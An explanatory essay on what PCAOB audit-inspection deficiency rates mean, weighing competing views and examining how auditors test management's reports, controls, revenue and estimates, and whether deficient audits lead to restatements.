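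In 2025 the PCAOB's deficiency rate halved for the US members of the big networks but rose slightly for their foreign members. IFIAR's worldwide figure also rose slightly. The networks share methods and software across borders, so if a new audit technique had produced the US improvement, results in other countries should have improved somewhat too, unless the US firms adopted it first.

### In what sense the rates have persisted

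Within six years, the all-firm deficiency rate rose by more than half and then fell by half, while the Big Four's rate doubled and then dropped to a third of its peak. No firm's rate has stayed high, as the results for EY and BDO show.

Inspectors have found deficiencies every year and in every category of firm. In 2025, when the deficiency rate was the lowest since at least 2020, they judged that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence in roughly 180 of 780 audits. The rate was about one in three at the smaller US firms and more than one in two at non-affiliated firms abroad.

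The PCAOB also reported that the accounts with the most deficiencies stay much the same from year to year. In 2024 they again included revenue, along with inventory, acquisitions, investments and expected losses on loans. Many of these accounts depend on estimates, and inspectors return to them each year, which keeps the number of findings up. But deficiencies also occur outside the difficult accounts. Inspectors found them in 14% of the more routine areas they reviewed in 2022, such as debt, equity and ordinary expenses, and in 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

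## Four views of what the deficiency rates mean

A deficiency rate depends on how well auditors work, which audits the inspectors choose, and how strictly they judge them. The PCAOB's past leaders mostly blamed the auditors for high rates, while audit firms blame the way inspectors select and judge their work. Other critics think the rate changes with the PCAOB's leadership. A group of academics blames the problem on companies hiring and paying their own auditors.

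### Auditors check too little and need an inspector

By mid-2011, PCAOB inspectors had reviewed more than 2,800 audits by the largest firms and found hundreds of what they considered audit failures. James Doty, the board's new chair, reported these totals in *Rethinking the Relevance, Credibility and Transparency of Audits* (2011) and blamed the pressure to please the clients who pay for the audit. He thought few auditors knowingly compromise their integrity, but that well-intentioned ones fail to notice their own bias.

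One of Doty's examples involved no difficult estimate. An audit team knew that its client had not signed a significant contract until the early hours of the fourth quarter. The partner let the company book the deal in the third quarter anyway, which allowed it to meet its earnings target. The firm had audited that company for almost 50 years. He also described a partner who took credit in his self-assessment for overcoming "long-standing barriers against non-audit services" at two companies he audited.

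Firms sometimes told audit committees that a finding reflected incomplete paperwork or a reasonable difference of opinion. Doty called such claims "seriously suspect" because a group of experienced auditors on the inspection staff had already considered and rejected them. He told a Senate subcommittee that a finding need not mean the accounts are wrong (Doty 2011, *Statement of James R. Doty*). But he complained that investors had not received the assurance they were promised, and that firms were not consistently going back to do the missing work.

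Doty also thought outsiders found problems the profession had missed. Accountant.nl's *Scherpe kritiek PCAOB op objectiviteit accountantscontrole* (2011) quotes him contrasting what PCAOB inspectors had found in eight years with the profession's "quarter century of self examination".

Erica Williams, who became chair in 2022, called a 40% deficiency rate "completely unacceptable" in *Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates* (2023), because it meant that firms had signed opinions without completing the work. She urged audit committees to question their auditors about inspection results, and investors to press companies to hire firms with good records. She also noted that some firms had far fewer deficiencies than others. Sloan (2024) reports in *The accounting crisis everybody seems to ignore* that the 2022 inspections found deficiencies in 9% of the PwC audits examined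 and almost half of the EY audits. The two firms have different clients, but the same regulator inspected both, so its strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

When rates fell in 2024, the PCAOB said the improvement followed its own "focused efforts" to make firms do better. The timing fits, but the board had also been inspecting these firms throughout the three years when rates rose. In *Twenty Years, Forty %* (2023), Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, told Williams that the regulator would seem to bear some responsibility for "such widespread failure".

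Investor and labour groups defend the inspection of individual audits. In March 2026 the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, asked for comments on making firms' quality control systems, rather than individual audits, the core of inspections. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) and nine other organisations, including the AFL-CIO, objected that an inspector can evaluate a quality control system only by looking at the audits it produces. The largest firms also look at individual audits in their own internal inspections. The groups also feared that investors would see few of the findings, because quality control criticisms mostly stay secret.

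If Doty and Williams are right, a company's power over its reviewer will weaken the review in other fields too, such as when a carmaker runs its own crash tests and pays an outside laboratory to check the results. The remedy would be a public body that can inspect the laboratory's files without either party's consent and publish what it finds.

### The rates overstate failure

The Center for Audit Quality, the trade association of public company auditors, argues that readers mistake a finding about the auditor's work for a finding about the company's accounts. In August 2026 it wrote that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were misstated or that investors received wrong information, and that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 had led to a restatement. It also objected that inspectors concentrate on risky audits. The evidence for that objection is mixed, since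 audits chosen at random were about as likely to be deficient as risky ones in 2023 but only half as likely in 2024.

A more serious objection concerns the standard of proof. EY (2026) told the PCAOB that in some Part I.A findings it had seen, it was not clear that the audit opinion lacked support once other relevant factors were considered. EY wants inspectors to weigh materiality and the "totality of evidence". Suppose an auditor fails to test a report listing $400,000 of discounts at a company with $1 billion of sales, but confirms most of the revenue through customers and bank records. An inspector could fault the untested report, while EY would ask whether the opinion was still sound. EY also says that judgments about how much evidence is enough vary between inspectors and from year to year.

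The PCAOB's definition of a Part I.A deficiency already requires that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. EY's complaint is therefore about how inspectors apply the definition. Outsiders cannot check whether the complaint is right because the arguments over individual findings are confidential. EY had the highest deficiency rate of the Big Four from 2022 to 2024, so it has plenty of experience with disputed findings and a strong interest in discounting them.

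Julie Bell Lindsay, the head of the Center for Audit Quality, compared some findings to a "foot foul", a technical breach with no effect on the game. Sloan reported that she was responding to a case at PwC in which an employee was auditing PayPal while their spouse had a balance on Venmo, a payment service PayPal owns. The case is a poor example for the deficiency rate, because a breach of the independence rules belongs in Part I.C and does not count towards the rate. Peirce made the more relevant point that a rate is less informative if it combines major deficiencies with "foot faults".

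Some investors have a similar complaint. At an April 2026 meeting of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, Diana Glassman of the investment manager Federated Hermes called inspection reports "very noisy", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board’s credibility problem*. Ken Goldman, a former chief financial officer of Yahoo, wanted the reports to separate real errors from "paperwork issues".

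Strict inspection could also make audits worse. The speech *PCAOB's Audit Regulations 2025 & Beyond* describes a hypothetical audit firm that adopts an AI model to help test a company's records. Inspectors demand so much detail about the model that the firm goes back to checking samples by hand, which is easier to defend. The risk is real, since a firm that fears findings may choose the method that is easiest to document over the one most likely to catch an error.

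A senior partner at a Big Four firm told Sloan that the "ultimate test" was investors' continued confidence in US markets. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, thought markets didn't react to inspection reports because investors were "blissfully unaware" and assumed that the system worked. Calm markets are consistent with both views, so they are weak evidence for either.

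Applied to crash testing, the firms' argument would mean that a badly documented review does not make a car unsafe. A count of faulty reviews alone would then mislead buyers, so an inspector of the laboratories would have to publish how serious each fault was and whether it could have changed the verdict on the car.

### The rate also measures the inspector

The PCAOB decides what counts as a deficiency, so the deficiency rate can change even if auditors' work does not. George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, suspects this happened in 2025. In his post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, he asks whether the Big Four's rate fell suddenly more because the regulator was "growing lax" than because audits improved, though he concedes that any answer is speculative.

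In 2023, when rates were rising, Peirce had raised the opposite possibility, that inspections had become more severe. She asked Williams whether part of the increase came from reporting problems that inspectors would once have raised informally. Like Kramer, who worries about leniency, she doubted that the rate reflected only the auditors' work.

The board's leadership has changed often enough to make this plausible. Jascob (2019) reported that William Duhnke, then chair, was reworking inspections after the SEC had replaced all five board members. Duhnke lost his job in 2021, and Williams followed and promised tougher enforcement. In December 2025, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that a fresh look at inspections could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings". Six weeks later, the SEC named another new chair and new board members. King & Spalding quotes Hohl in its advice to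 audit firms and argues that regulators may be signalling that inspectors "overstepped" in recent years by issuing rigid comments on individual audits.

However, changes in leadership do not match every change in the rates. Rates started rising in the 2021 inspections, before Williams took office, and fell in 2024 while she was still urging firms to improve.

Critics also point to the movement of staff between the PCAOB and the firms it inspects. In 2019, POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, found from LinkedIn profiles that a large percentage of PCAOB employees had worked for the Big Four. KPMG hired PCAOB staff partly to find out in advance which of its audits inspectors would choose, which led to a scandal. Rajgopal told Sloan that the SEC's chief accountants, whose office oversees the PCAOB, had long tended to come from Big Four firms and return to them with a promotion.

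A more favourable reading is that firms hire former PCAOB staff to learn how to comply better. In George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024), Steve Maex explains that firms began hiring many PCAOB employees after weak inspection reports in the early 2010s, ostensibly for this reason. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that large firms with more reported deficiencies went on to hire more of these people. They identified 104 former inspection staff who took senior jobs at the 11 largest firms, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, which publicised the study. Firms that hired more of them later had fewer deficiencies. The new hires may have improved the audits, or they may have known what their former colleagues would look for.

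Anyone who relies on an inspector's figures, in auditing or elsewhere, would then need a second measure that the inspector does not control. For example, a separate team could judge a sample of the same files without knowing the first result.

### The company should not choose its reviewer

Max Bazerman and his co-authors have argued since the 1990s that inspection cannot make auditors impartial, because companies hire, pay and can dismiss them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that people who benefit from one answer find the evidence for it more convincing without realising it, and does not accuse auditors of corruption. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their version of this idea "moral seduction theory". Nathan Lundstrom, a business professor who spent five years as an auditor, calls the arrangement "an odd business model" in the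 University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), because auditors have to please the client whose mistakes they are looking for.

Bazerman tested the idea on 139 auditors, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. He gave them five ambiguous accounting cases and told half of them to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for a company that did business with it. The first group was 30% more likely to find that the audited company's numbers complied with US accounting rules. For example, if half of the second group approved a figure, about 65% of the first group would have approved it.

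No one in the experiment had a fee at stake, so a real client might create a stronger bias. But the participants judged short written cases alone, without the supervision and second review that a real audit receives.

If the bias is unconscious, penalties will not remove it, because auditors do not think they are doing anything wrong. According to a summary by James Martin, Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore also doubted the other usual remedies. Investors cannot properly allow for a conflict of interest that an auditor discloses, and disclosing it may make the auditor more biased. Stricter accounting rules don't help much, since even a little ambiguity leaves room for bias. On this argument, an inspector can make auditors collect more evidence, but they will still interpret it in the client's favour.

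Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, wants to change who hires the auditor. In *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006), he describes a scheme in which companies would buy "financial statement insurance" instead of appointing their own auditors. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and would compensate investors, up to an agreed limit, for losses caused by misrepresentation in the accounts. Since the insurer would have to pay for errors the auditor missed, it would want the auditor to find them.

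The company would publish its coverage and its premium. If two similar companies each bought $100 million of cover, and one paid $500,000 a year while the other paid $2 million, investors could infer that the insurer trusted the first company's accounts more. Companies would then compete for low premiums by improving their accounts, which ERIM's *Financial Statements Insurance* describes as "a flight to high audit quality". Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath, in *Financial Statements Insurance*, analysed the scheme in a formal model and concluded that under existing rules, when companies have enough to gain from raising money, poor accounts let weak companies attract too much of it compared with strong ones.

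*The Economist* called Ronen's idea "the most elegant solution" in a 2014 article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014). His proposal would still leave some conflicts of interest. Insurers would compete for the company's business, and one might go easy on a large customer to keep it. An insurer would also gain from disputing investors' claims, and would have little reason to look for errors that cost more than its coverage limit.

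There are other ways to take the choice of auditor away from the company. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* suggests that a regulator or stock exchange could assign auditors, or a "Red Team" could earn a bounty for each problem it finds. Doty was willing to consider making companies change audit firms after a fixed term. A commission set up by the accounting profession had rejected that idea in 1978 because it expected the changes to be expensive and to waste what an auditor learns about a company over time.

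The payment arrangement has stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain why deficiency rates rise and fall, but it may explain why deficiencies never disappear. Applied to crash tests, Bazerman's argument implies a rule that the carmaker pays into a common fund and someone else picks the laboratory. Researchers have tried a similar reform with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

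### Where the evidence could decide

These views overlap. Doty agreed with Bazerman that auditors are unconsciously biased, but thought inspection could counteract the bias. EY's complaint that inspectors are inconsistent also supports the view that the rate measures the inspector. Their proponents still disagree on four questions.

- **What do the findings say about how auditors handle management's evidence?** If auditors often accept a company's reports and estimates without testing them, Doty and Bazerman have a strong case. If most findings concern an extra test that would have added little, EY does.
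- **Do deficient audits go with wrong accounts?** The firms' position depends on the link being weak. But few corrected accounts could also mean that nobody went back to look for the errors.
- **Does inspection change what auditors do?** Williams's claim requires better audits, and a falling deficiency rate is not enough to establish that. Firms might only have learned to document their work in the way inspectors like.
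- **Does the inspector stay independent?** If its standards shift with each new board, or soften for the largest firms, a low rate could mean good audits or a lenient inspector.

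## What the findings show about checking management's evidence

Auditors work mostly with evidence that management prepared, such as company reports and estimates. PCAOB standards allow this if the auditor tests the evidence before relying on it. Many Part I.A deficiencies are failures to test it. The main standards involved are AS 1105 on audit evidence, AS 2201 on internal controls, AS 2301 on responding to risk, and AS 2501 on estimates.

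### Untested company reports

Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses a company report must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. To check accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the report and compares them with original documents. To check completeness, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping records, and see whether each item appears in the report, because a sample drawn from the report cannot reveal missing entries.

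The PCAOB's staff update on the 2024 inspections describes an audit team that used a company's year-end inventory listing without testing it or checking that it included all the corrections from the physical count. Suppose warehouse staff had found 300 pallets missing but left that correction off the list. An auditor who checked only the listed corrections would find nothing wrong, and the accounts could still include the missing goods. The update also describes an audit of another company's subsidiary, where the team only reviewed the company's own inventory reconciliation.

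The same gap can defeat a test for fraud. Auditors examine a selection of journal entries for signs of manipulation, but some teams did not check that the list they selected from was complete. An executive could hide a false entry by keeping it off that list.

The problem also occurs when auditors use software. Some auditors test revenue with a program that measures how closely revenue moves with other figures, such as certain costs. PCAOB staff found teams that had not properly evaluated the data they put into this analysis. In some cases, the team noticed that part of the data was unrelated to revenue but did not consider how that might affect the test.

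Flook reported that the most common Part I.A deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025 concerned estimates and the testing of data or reports. The PCAOB has also treated inadequate testing of data or reports as a fault in firms' quality control. In a sample criticism from 2024, it said a firm's system did not provide reasonable assurance that staff would establish a proper basis for relying on data or reports.

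### Controls that consist of a manager's review

Many of a company's controls consist of a manager looking at a figure and approving it. For example, a finance director might review and sign the sales forecast used to value an acquired business. The signature is evidence of approval, but the auditor cannot tell from it what the director compared the forecast with, how large a discrepancy would have prompted a question, or whether the director ever asked one.

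AS 2201 requires the auditor to test whether such a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. In several of the PCAOB's examples, the audit team had not evaluated the steps the reviewer took to judge projected revenue growth and costs, or the assumptions used to value securities. In another, the team did not consider that the reviewer had incomplete information and therefore couldn't catch errors in the figures they hadn't received.

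At some smaller companies, one person could prepare a journal entry and post it to the accounts without anyone's approval. The audit teams had not identified and tested any control that addressed this risk.

A weak test of a control can also weaken the rest of the audit, because auditors often do less direct testing where they believe a control works. An auditor who planned to examine 60 invoices might examine 25 after concluding that a manager reviews all large sales. If the auditor never found out how the manager does those reviews, the auditor has relied on the company's assurance about its own checks instead of examining the other 35 invoices.

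### Revenue tests that do not match the risk

AS 2301 requires auditors to obtain stronger evidence where the risk of a material misstatement is higher. Auditors must presume a risk of fraud in revenue unless they can justify a different conclusion. The PCAOB's staff describe teams that neither identified this risk nor explained why it did not apply. Other teams did not ask the company's customers to confirm what they owed, or record why they had decided not to.

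Some teams tested a sample that did not represent each type of sale. Suppose a company issues 4,000 invoices for hardware and 12 for software licences, and the licences bring in a fifth of its revenue. A random sample of 50 invoices would probably include no licences. But licences leave no shipping record, so they may need more attention than the hardware.

In other audits, the team did no work on the significant assumptions behind revenue from long contracts. A builder with a $100 million contract might expect total costs of $80 million. Once it has spent $40 million, it treats the job as half finished and records $50 million of revenue. If the job will actually cost $100 million, it is only 40% finished and the builder has recorded $10 million too much. Checking the $40 million against suppliers' invoices would not reveal this, because the error is in the forecast of total costs.

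Flook gives the 2025 results for revenue at the six largest US firms:

| Firm | Audits in which inspectors reviewed revenue | Audits with a revenue deficiency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 51 | 3 | 6% |
| EY | 42 | 1 | 2% |
| KPMG | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| PwC | 49 | 3 | 6% |
| BDO | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Grant Thornton | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Total | 227 | 16 | 7% |

These firms had 39 deficient audits, so revenue was a problem in about two fifths of them. The proportion was similar at the Big Four and at the other two firms, but it varied from firm to firm. Revenue was a problem in all three of Deloitte's deficient audits and in only one of KPMG's eight. PwC's deficiencies mainly concerned revenue and long-lived assets, according to Accounting Today.

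Revenue produces many findings partly because inspectors review it so often. They reviewed it in 227 of the 312 audits. They reviewed inventory in 20 audits each at EY and KPMG and found two deficiencies in those 40 reviews (5%). These numbers are too small to show which account auditors test worse.

Regulators elsewhere report the same weakness. Inspectors in Abu Dhabi's financial centre reviewed 46 audit files in 2025. Their findings again most often concerned revenue recognition, according to WAM's *ADGM Registration Authority more than doubles audit inspections* (2026), and insufficient professional scepticism was another recurring problem.

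### Estimates that rest on management's assumptions

An auditor can't check an accounting estimate against an invoice. AS 2501 lets the auditor test how the company produced the estimate, build an independent one, use evidence from events after the accounting date, or combine these methods. The PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates*, a staff guide for auditors, reports that inspectors continue to find deficiencies in this work.

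In one audit, the team evaluated an estimate's significant assumptions only by reading the company's own memorandums about the estimate. Other teams relied on specialists the company had engaged, without testing the information the company had given them. A valuation expert can apply a sound method to a bad sales forecast and get a wrong answer. An expert quoted in the Journal of Accountancy therefore urges auditors to ask whether management's assumptions are reasonable, as well as whether the specialist is qualified and objective.

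A bank's allowance for credit losses, its estimate of how much borrowers will fail to repay, shows what each kind of test can achieve. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to businesses. Its managers grade $900 million of the loans as sound and expect to lose 1% of it. They grade the other $100 million as weak and expect to lose 10%. The allowance is $9 million plus $10 million, or $19 million.

Suppose the estimate has three faults. Loan officers have graded $50 million of weak loans as sound. The 10% loss rate comes from a period of few defaults, while the bank's recent losses on weak loans have been 14%. Many of the sound loans are secured by office buildings that are losing tenants, and other banks with similar loans now expect to lose 2% of them, but this bank's records contain no such losses yet.

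| What the auditor does | Resulting allowance | Error caught at this step | Errors still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats management's calculation | $19.0m | A slip in the spreadsheet, if there is one | Wrong grades, old loss rate, office risk |
| Also checks the grades against borrowers' files | $23.5m | $50m of weak loans in the wrong grade | Old loss rate, office risk |
| Also checks the loss rates against the bank's recent losses | $29.5m | 10% where recent losses were 14% | Office risk |
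| Builds an estimate from the corrected grades and other banks' loss rates | $38.0m | Losses that the bank's history does not contain | Errors in the outside data |

Repeating the calculation produces the same figure as in the accounts, even though the allowance should be twice as large. If the bank had reported a profit of $60 million, the missing $19 million would be almost a third of that profit.

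Several of the deficiencies that PCAOB staff found in bank audits correspond to the second and third rows. Some audit teams did not sufficiently test loan grades, or chose loans that did not represent the whole portfolio. Others did not sufficiently test the reports that supported significant assumptions. One team did nothing to identify the assumptions behind an "unallocated" reserve, an amount that the bank had not assigned to particular loans.

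An independent estimate still relies on management for any input the auditor doesn't replace. If the auditor used other banks' loss rates but kept management's grades, the result would be $32 million, and the auditor would miss the $6 million effect of the misgraded loans. Independent estimates are also less precise. Outside data might support any figure from $28 million to $48 million. The auditor could then reject management's $19 million figure, but would have more trouble objecting if management raised it to $29 million.

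Auditors can also compare earlier estimates with what happened later, as the accounting firm Smolin explains to its clients. If borrowers repeatedly defaulted on more than the bank had allowed for, the auditor would have reason to doubt the bank's current estimate. This comparison can show that a bank's estimates tend to be too optimistic, but it would not have revealed the new risk from empty offices.

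### Why auditors start from management's figure

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit fair values and impairments (write-downs of assets that have lost value). The auditors overwhelmingly chose to check the details of management's estimate rather than use the other available methods. They tended to verify one element at a time and did not critically examine the estimate as a whole.

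In the bank example, an auditor working this way might check the loss rates, the grades and the calculation without asking why the allowance had hardly changed while office buildings were emptying. The interviewees likewise said that auditors failed to notice when an estimate conflicted with other company data or outside conditions, and that they relied too heavily on specialists to find and challenge the important assumptions.

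Griffith and colleagues identified two root causes. Auditing standards and firms' policies emphasised checking management's model, and firms divided the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. An auditor may know that a client is losing customers, while the valuation specialist knows how sensitive the model is to sales growth. Unless they put these facts together, neither will see that the valuation is too high. Auditors had also taken a routine that works well for accounts with little uncertainty, such as matching payments to a bank statement, and applied it to uncertain estimates.

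According to the same study, the way regulators inspected audits reinforced these habits. An inspector can tell from a file whether the auditor tested each assumption, but it is harder to tell whether anyone thought about the estimate as a whole. A firm that wants to avoid inspection findings will therefore make sure its files show a test for every assumption.

Interviews with 24 people cannot establish how common a practice is, and the study's account of root causes is the researchers' interpretation. Still, the researchers predicted that the problems would persist, and the 2024 inspections found auditors making much the same mistakes nine years later, after the PCAOB had revised its standard on estimates.

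Another explanation is that auditors are unconsciously loyal to the client, which Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman called "moral seduction" in 2006. Their article develops a theory and reports no new experiment. Bazerman's experiment with auditors who imagined working for the audited company provides more direct evidence.

Auditors can also favour management's figure even when they feel no loyalty to the client. The PCAOB's staff warn that auditors may "anchor on management's estimates", which means starting from the company's number and adjusting it too little. They may also give too much weight to evidence that supports the number. An auditor who first sees an allowance of $19 million may think $23 million is cautious, while one who started with other banks' losses would think it far too low.

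The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is loyalty to the company, someone else should choose and pay the auditor. If the cause is anchoring, or the habit of checking management's model piece by piece, an auditor chosen and paid by someone else would make the same mistakes. It would then be better to have auditors form their own expectation before they see management's figure.

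Inspection findings cannot show whether loyalty to the client causes audit deficiencies. Such loyalty should produce errors that mostly favour the client, but inspectors usually lack the information to judge whether the accounts contain an error at all. Some lapses clearly have nothing to do with pleasing a client, because no company benefits from them. For example, auditors keep filing late or incomplete versions of Form AP, which names the partner in charge and the firms that took part in an audit.

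### Deadlines, staffing and fees

Workload pressure is also a plausible cause, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The PCAOB's staff credited part of the improvement in 2024 to better training and closer supervision. That year they also criticized firms' quality control over partners' supervision of audits and over the required second review of each audit. EY told Flook that its low deficiency rate in 2025 resulted directly from investing $1 billion in technology and staff. This suggests that resources matter, although EY has an obvious interest in saying so.

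Too much work can delay a firm's audits. After the SEC barred BF Borgers in May 2024, its clients needed new auditors, and many also needed old accounts re-audited. Fruci & Associates II took on many of these clients. One of them, NEXT-ChemX, said Fruci had been unable to finish re-auditing its 2023 accounts because of a "vastly increased workload", according to the National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports*. The company then filed its 2024 accounts without an audit opinion, and Fruci didn't sign one until September 2026. The delay is not evidence that the audit was careless.

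The effect of fees is harder to isolate because published inspection findings do not state the fee or the hours for each deficient audit. A low fee could leave too few hours for testing, and a high fee could make the firm reluctant to risk losing the client.

### Work that the auditor did but did not record

Audit firms sometimes respond to a PCAOB inspection finding by saying that the team did the work but failed to document it. Under AS 1215, the documentation standard, workpapers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and concluded. If the workpapers do not record a procedure, the firm must give inspectors persuasive other evidence that the team performed it. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough by itself.

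In the bank example, the firm could support its reply with a dated spreadsheet comparing loan grades with borrowers' files, even if someone had forgotten to add it to the workpapers, but not with a partner's recollection of discussing the grades.

This rule will sometimes make a sound audit count as deficient, though outsiders cannot tell how often. But if inspectors accepted unsupported recollections, a firm could answer almost any finding by claiming it had done the work. A record also lets the firm's second reviewer notice a gap before the firm signs its opinion.

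The objection fits some findings better than others. A team that decided not to confirm customers' debts may have had a good reason and not recorded it. Poor record-keeping is a less convincing explanation when a team tested the wrong sample of loans, or noticed irrelevant data in its revenue analysis and carried on. In those cases the workpapers show that the work itself was inadequate. The PCAOB also reports that firms often do additional work after a finding, which would seldom be necessary if only a note were missing.

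Workpapers can also make an audit look better than it was. The National Law Review reports that the SEC found BF Borgers had fabricated audit documentation, and that the firm's failures affected more than 1,500 filings. The PCAOB has since cut the time firms have to assemble their final workpapers from 45 days after releasing an audit report to 14, partly to leave less opportunity for improper changes. The change applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 for the largest firms, and a year later for the others. Auditors must still complete their testing before releasing the report, so the 14 days are for putting the file in order.

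### Reviewers in other fields

Auditors have detailed standards, access to the company's books, and banks and customers who can confirm some of the figures, and they know that an inspector may read their workpapers. Even so, some use reports they have not tested and assumptions they have not challenged. These findings suggest that other reviewers who depend on evidence from the party they review, but lack these advantages, could easily do the same.

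The findings do not establish that auditors fail because they depend on the company. Most of the evidence in any audit comes from the company, so most deficiencies would involve company evidence even if auditors handled outside evidence no better. Testing the claim would require comparing how often auditors mishandle each kind of evidence, and the PCAOB does not publish that comparison. Failure is also not inevitable, since in 2025 inspectors found a revenue deficiency in only eight of the 185 Big Four audits in which they reviewed revenue.

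Inspectors have a similar problem because they depend on the audit firm's workpapers. They would depend on the firm even more under the chair's plan to use firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. He said the plan could allow the board to inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law. But a firm's list of risky audits could be incomplete, just as a company's inventory listing can be. To find out whether a firm had left a bad audit off its list, inspectors would have to keep choosing some audits that were not on it.

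## Whether a deficient audit means wrong accounts

Few deficient audits lead to the discovery of an error in the company's accounts. PCAOB inspectors found 152 deficient audits at four of the six largest US audit firms from 2023 to 2025, and three of the audited companies restated their accounts as a result. The firms cite such figures in their defence, but these include only the errors that someone found.

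### Unsupported opinions, wrong opinions and restatements

Suppose an auditor accepts an inventory figure of $50 million without testing the list behind it. The audit opinion lacks support even if all the goods are in the warehouse and the opinion is right. If $20 million of the goods are missing, the opinion is wrong because the accounts contain a material misstatement. The company will restate its accounts only if someone discovers the shortfall and management accepts that a correction is needed.

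A Part I.A deficiency shows only that the audit opinion lacked support. Inspectors usually cannot tell whether the accounts are also wrong, although the PCAOB's staff update on the 2024 inspections notes that they occasionally have enough information to spot an apparent error.

An auditor can also misjudge a company's internal controls but be right about its accounts. If an employee can approve her own payments, the control is weak even in a year when she steals nothing.

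### The one restatement in 2025

The Center for Audit Quality reports one restatement among the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. It does not identify the audit, but the case appears to be one in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026). In connection with the inspection, a BDO client restated its accounts to correct a misstatement. BDO reissued its opinion on the accounts and changed its opinion on the client's internal control over financial reporting to adverse, meaning that the controls were not effective.

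A second company among the 312, a PwC client, also restated its accounts. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes the restatement as "unrelated to our review". The trade association's count and the PCAOB's own category of audits with an incorrect opinion therefore leave it out. Both count only errors that inspections brought to light, so they may understate the number of errors in the inspected companies' accounts.

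Dividing by all 312 audits also makes the link between deficient audits and restatements look weaker than it is. Inspectors found 39 of those audits deficient, and one restatement among 39 is about 3%.

An inspection can have consequences other than a restatement. A company can correct a smaller error by adjusting the old figures in its next filing, and an auditor can change only its opinion on ICFR. The PCAOB's reports on BDO, PwC and KPMG list these outcomes for three years of inspections, as does its *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026).

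| Outcome linked to the inspection, four firms, 2023–2025 | Audits | Share of the 152 deficient audits |
|---|---|---|
| Company restated its accounts | 3 | 2% |
| Company corrected an error or omission in a later filing | 3 | 2% |
| Only the reports on ICFR changed | 3 | 2% |
| None of these | 143 | 94% |

Including the smaller corrections triples the count, to about one deficient audit in 17.

Longer records give similar results. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, cites the Center for Audit Quality's analysis of 4,668 audits inspected from 2009 to 2022 at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year. The PCAOB found 1,451 of them deficient, and 37 of those, about 3%, led to a major restatement. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) cites commercial data with 4,412 deficient audits and 233 restatements between 2004 and 2021, or about 5%.

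An inspector who reports that nobody tested the inventory list has not confirmed that the inventory exists. The NACD article therefore goes too far in concluding that inspections have confirmed the firms' opinions 99% of the time.

### Who would find the error

The audit firm that signed the opinion is responsible for looking for errors, and if it found one, it would have to admit that it had missed it the first time. Many firms may search conscientiously, but the inspection reports list only the corrections that followed, not how many firms went back to the company's records or how thoroughly they searched.

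In 2024 two members of the PCAOB's board disagreed in public about how much restatements reveal about audit quality. *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*, by Soyoung Ho, reports that one of them, Christina Ho, thought the PCAOB was "painting a dire picture". She noted that restatements had fallen from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, and that fewer than 5% of the audits in the 2023 inspection reports had an incorrect opinion. Williams, then the chair, replied that poor audits can miss errors that never come to light, and so never lead to a restatement, unless the company changes auditors. She added that companies tend to restate more often when they change audit firms. This supports her argument, although some companies may change auditors because they already have accounting problems.

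Doxey and colleagues think most material errors would surface eventually. New partners, new finance chiefs and new audit firms all re-examine old figures, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to look for mistakes. The SEC also writes to companies about doubtful points in their filings. Doxey and colleagues cite a study of 6,702 cases in which a company received such letters in a given year. In only 211 of them, about 3%, did the company issue a restatement that seemed related to the SEC's questions. The study is better evidence than the inspection figures because the SEC questions the company directly, but management writes the answers and the SEC doesn't check them against the books.

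### How a weak audit can leave accurate accounts

The firms' position is strongest if only accuracy matters. Doxey and colleagues define audit quality as the accuracy and reliability with which an audit identifies material misstatements. By that measure, US audits have done well. Since 2007, major restatements have been rare compared with the 5% risk of a wrong opinion that is acceptable under a common rule of thumb. When companies disclose these restatements, the fall in share prices costs investors about $25 a year for every $100,000 of market value.

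The researchers also had 17 audit committee members choose between pairs of hypothetical auditors. A record of accurate opinions explained more of their choices than the auditor's inspection results did, and about as much as good communication did. The sample is small, and only 7% of the people contacted took part. One of the researchers holds a professorship named after EY and funded his work from it.

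Doxey and colleagues describe the usual objection to this definition, a thought experiment in which Auditor A does no work and signs a clean opinion, while Auditor B does a full audit and signs the same opinion. If the company's accounts happen to be right, both auditors are equally accurate. The researchers answer that people object to Auditor A because it would have missed an error if there had been one, so the objection is itself about accuracy.

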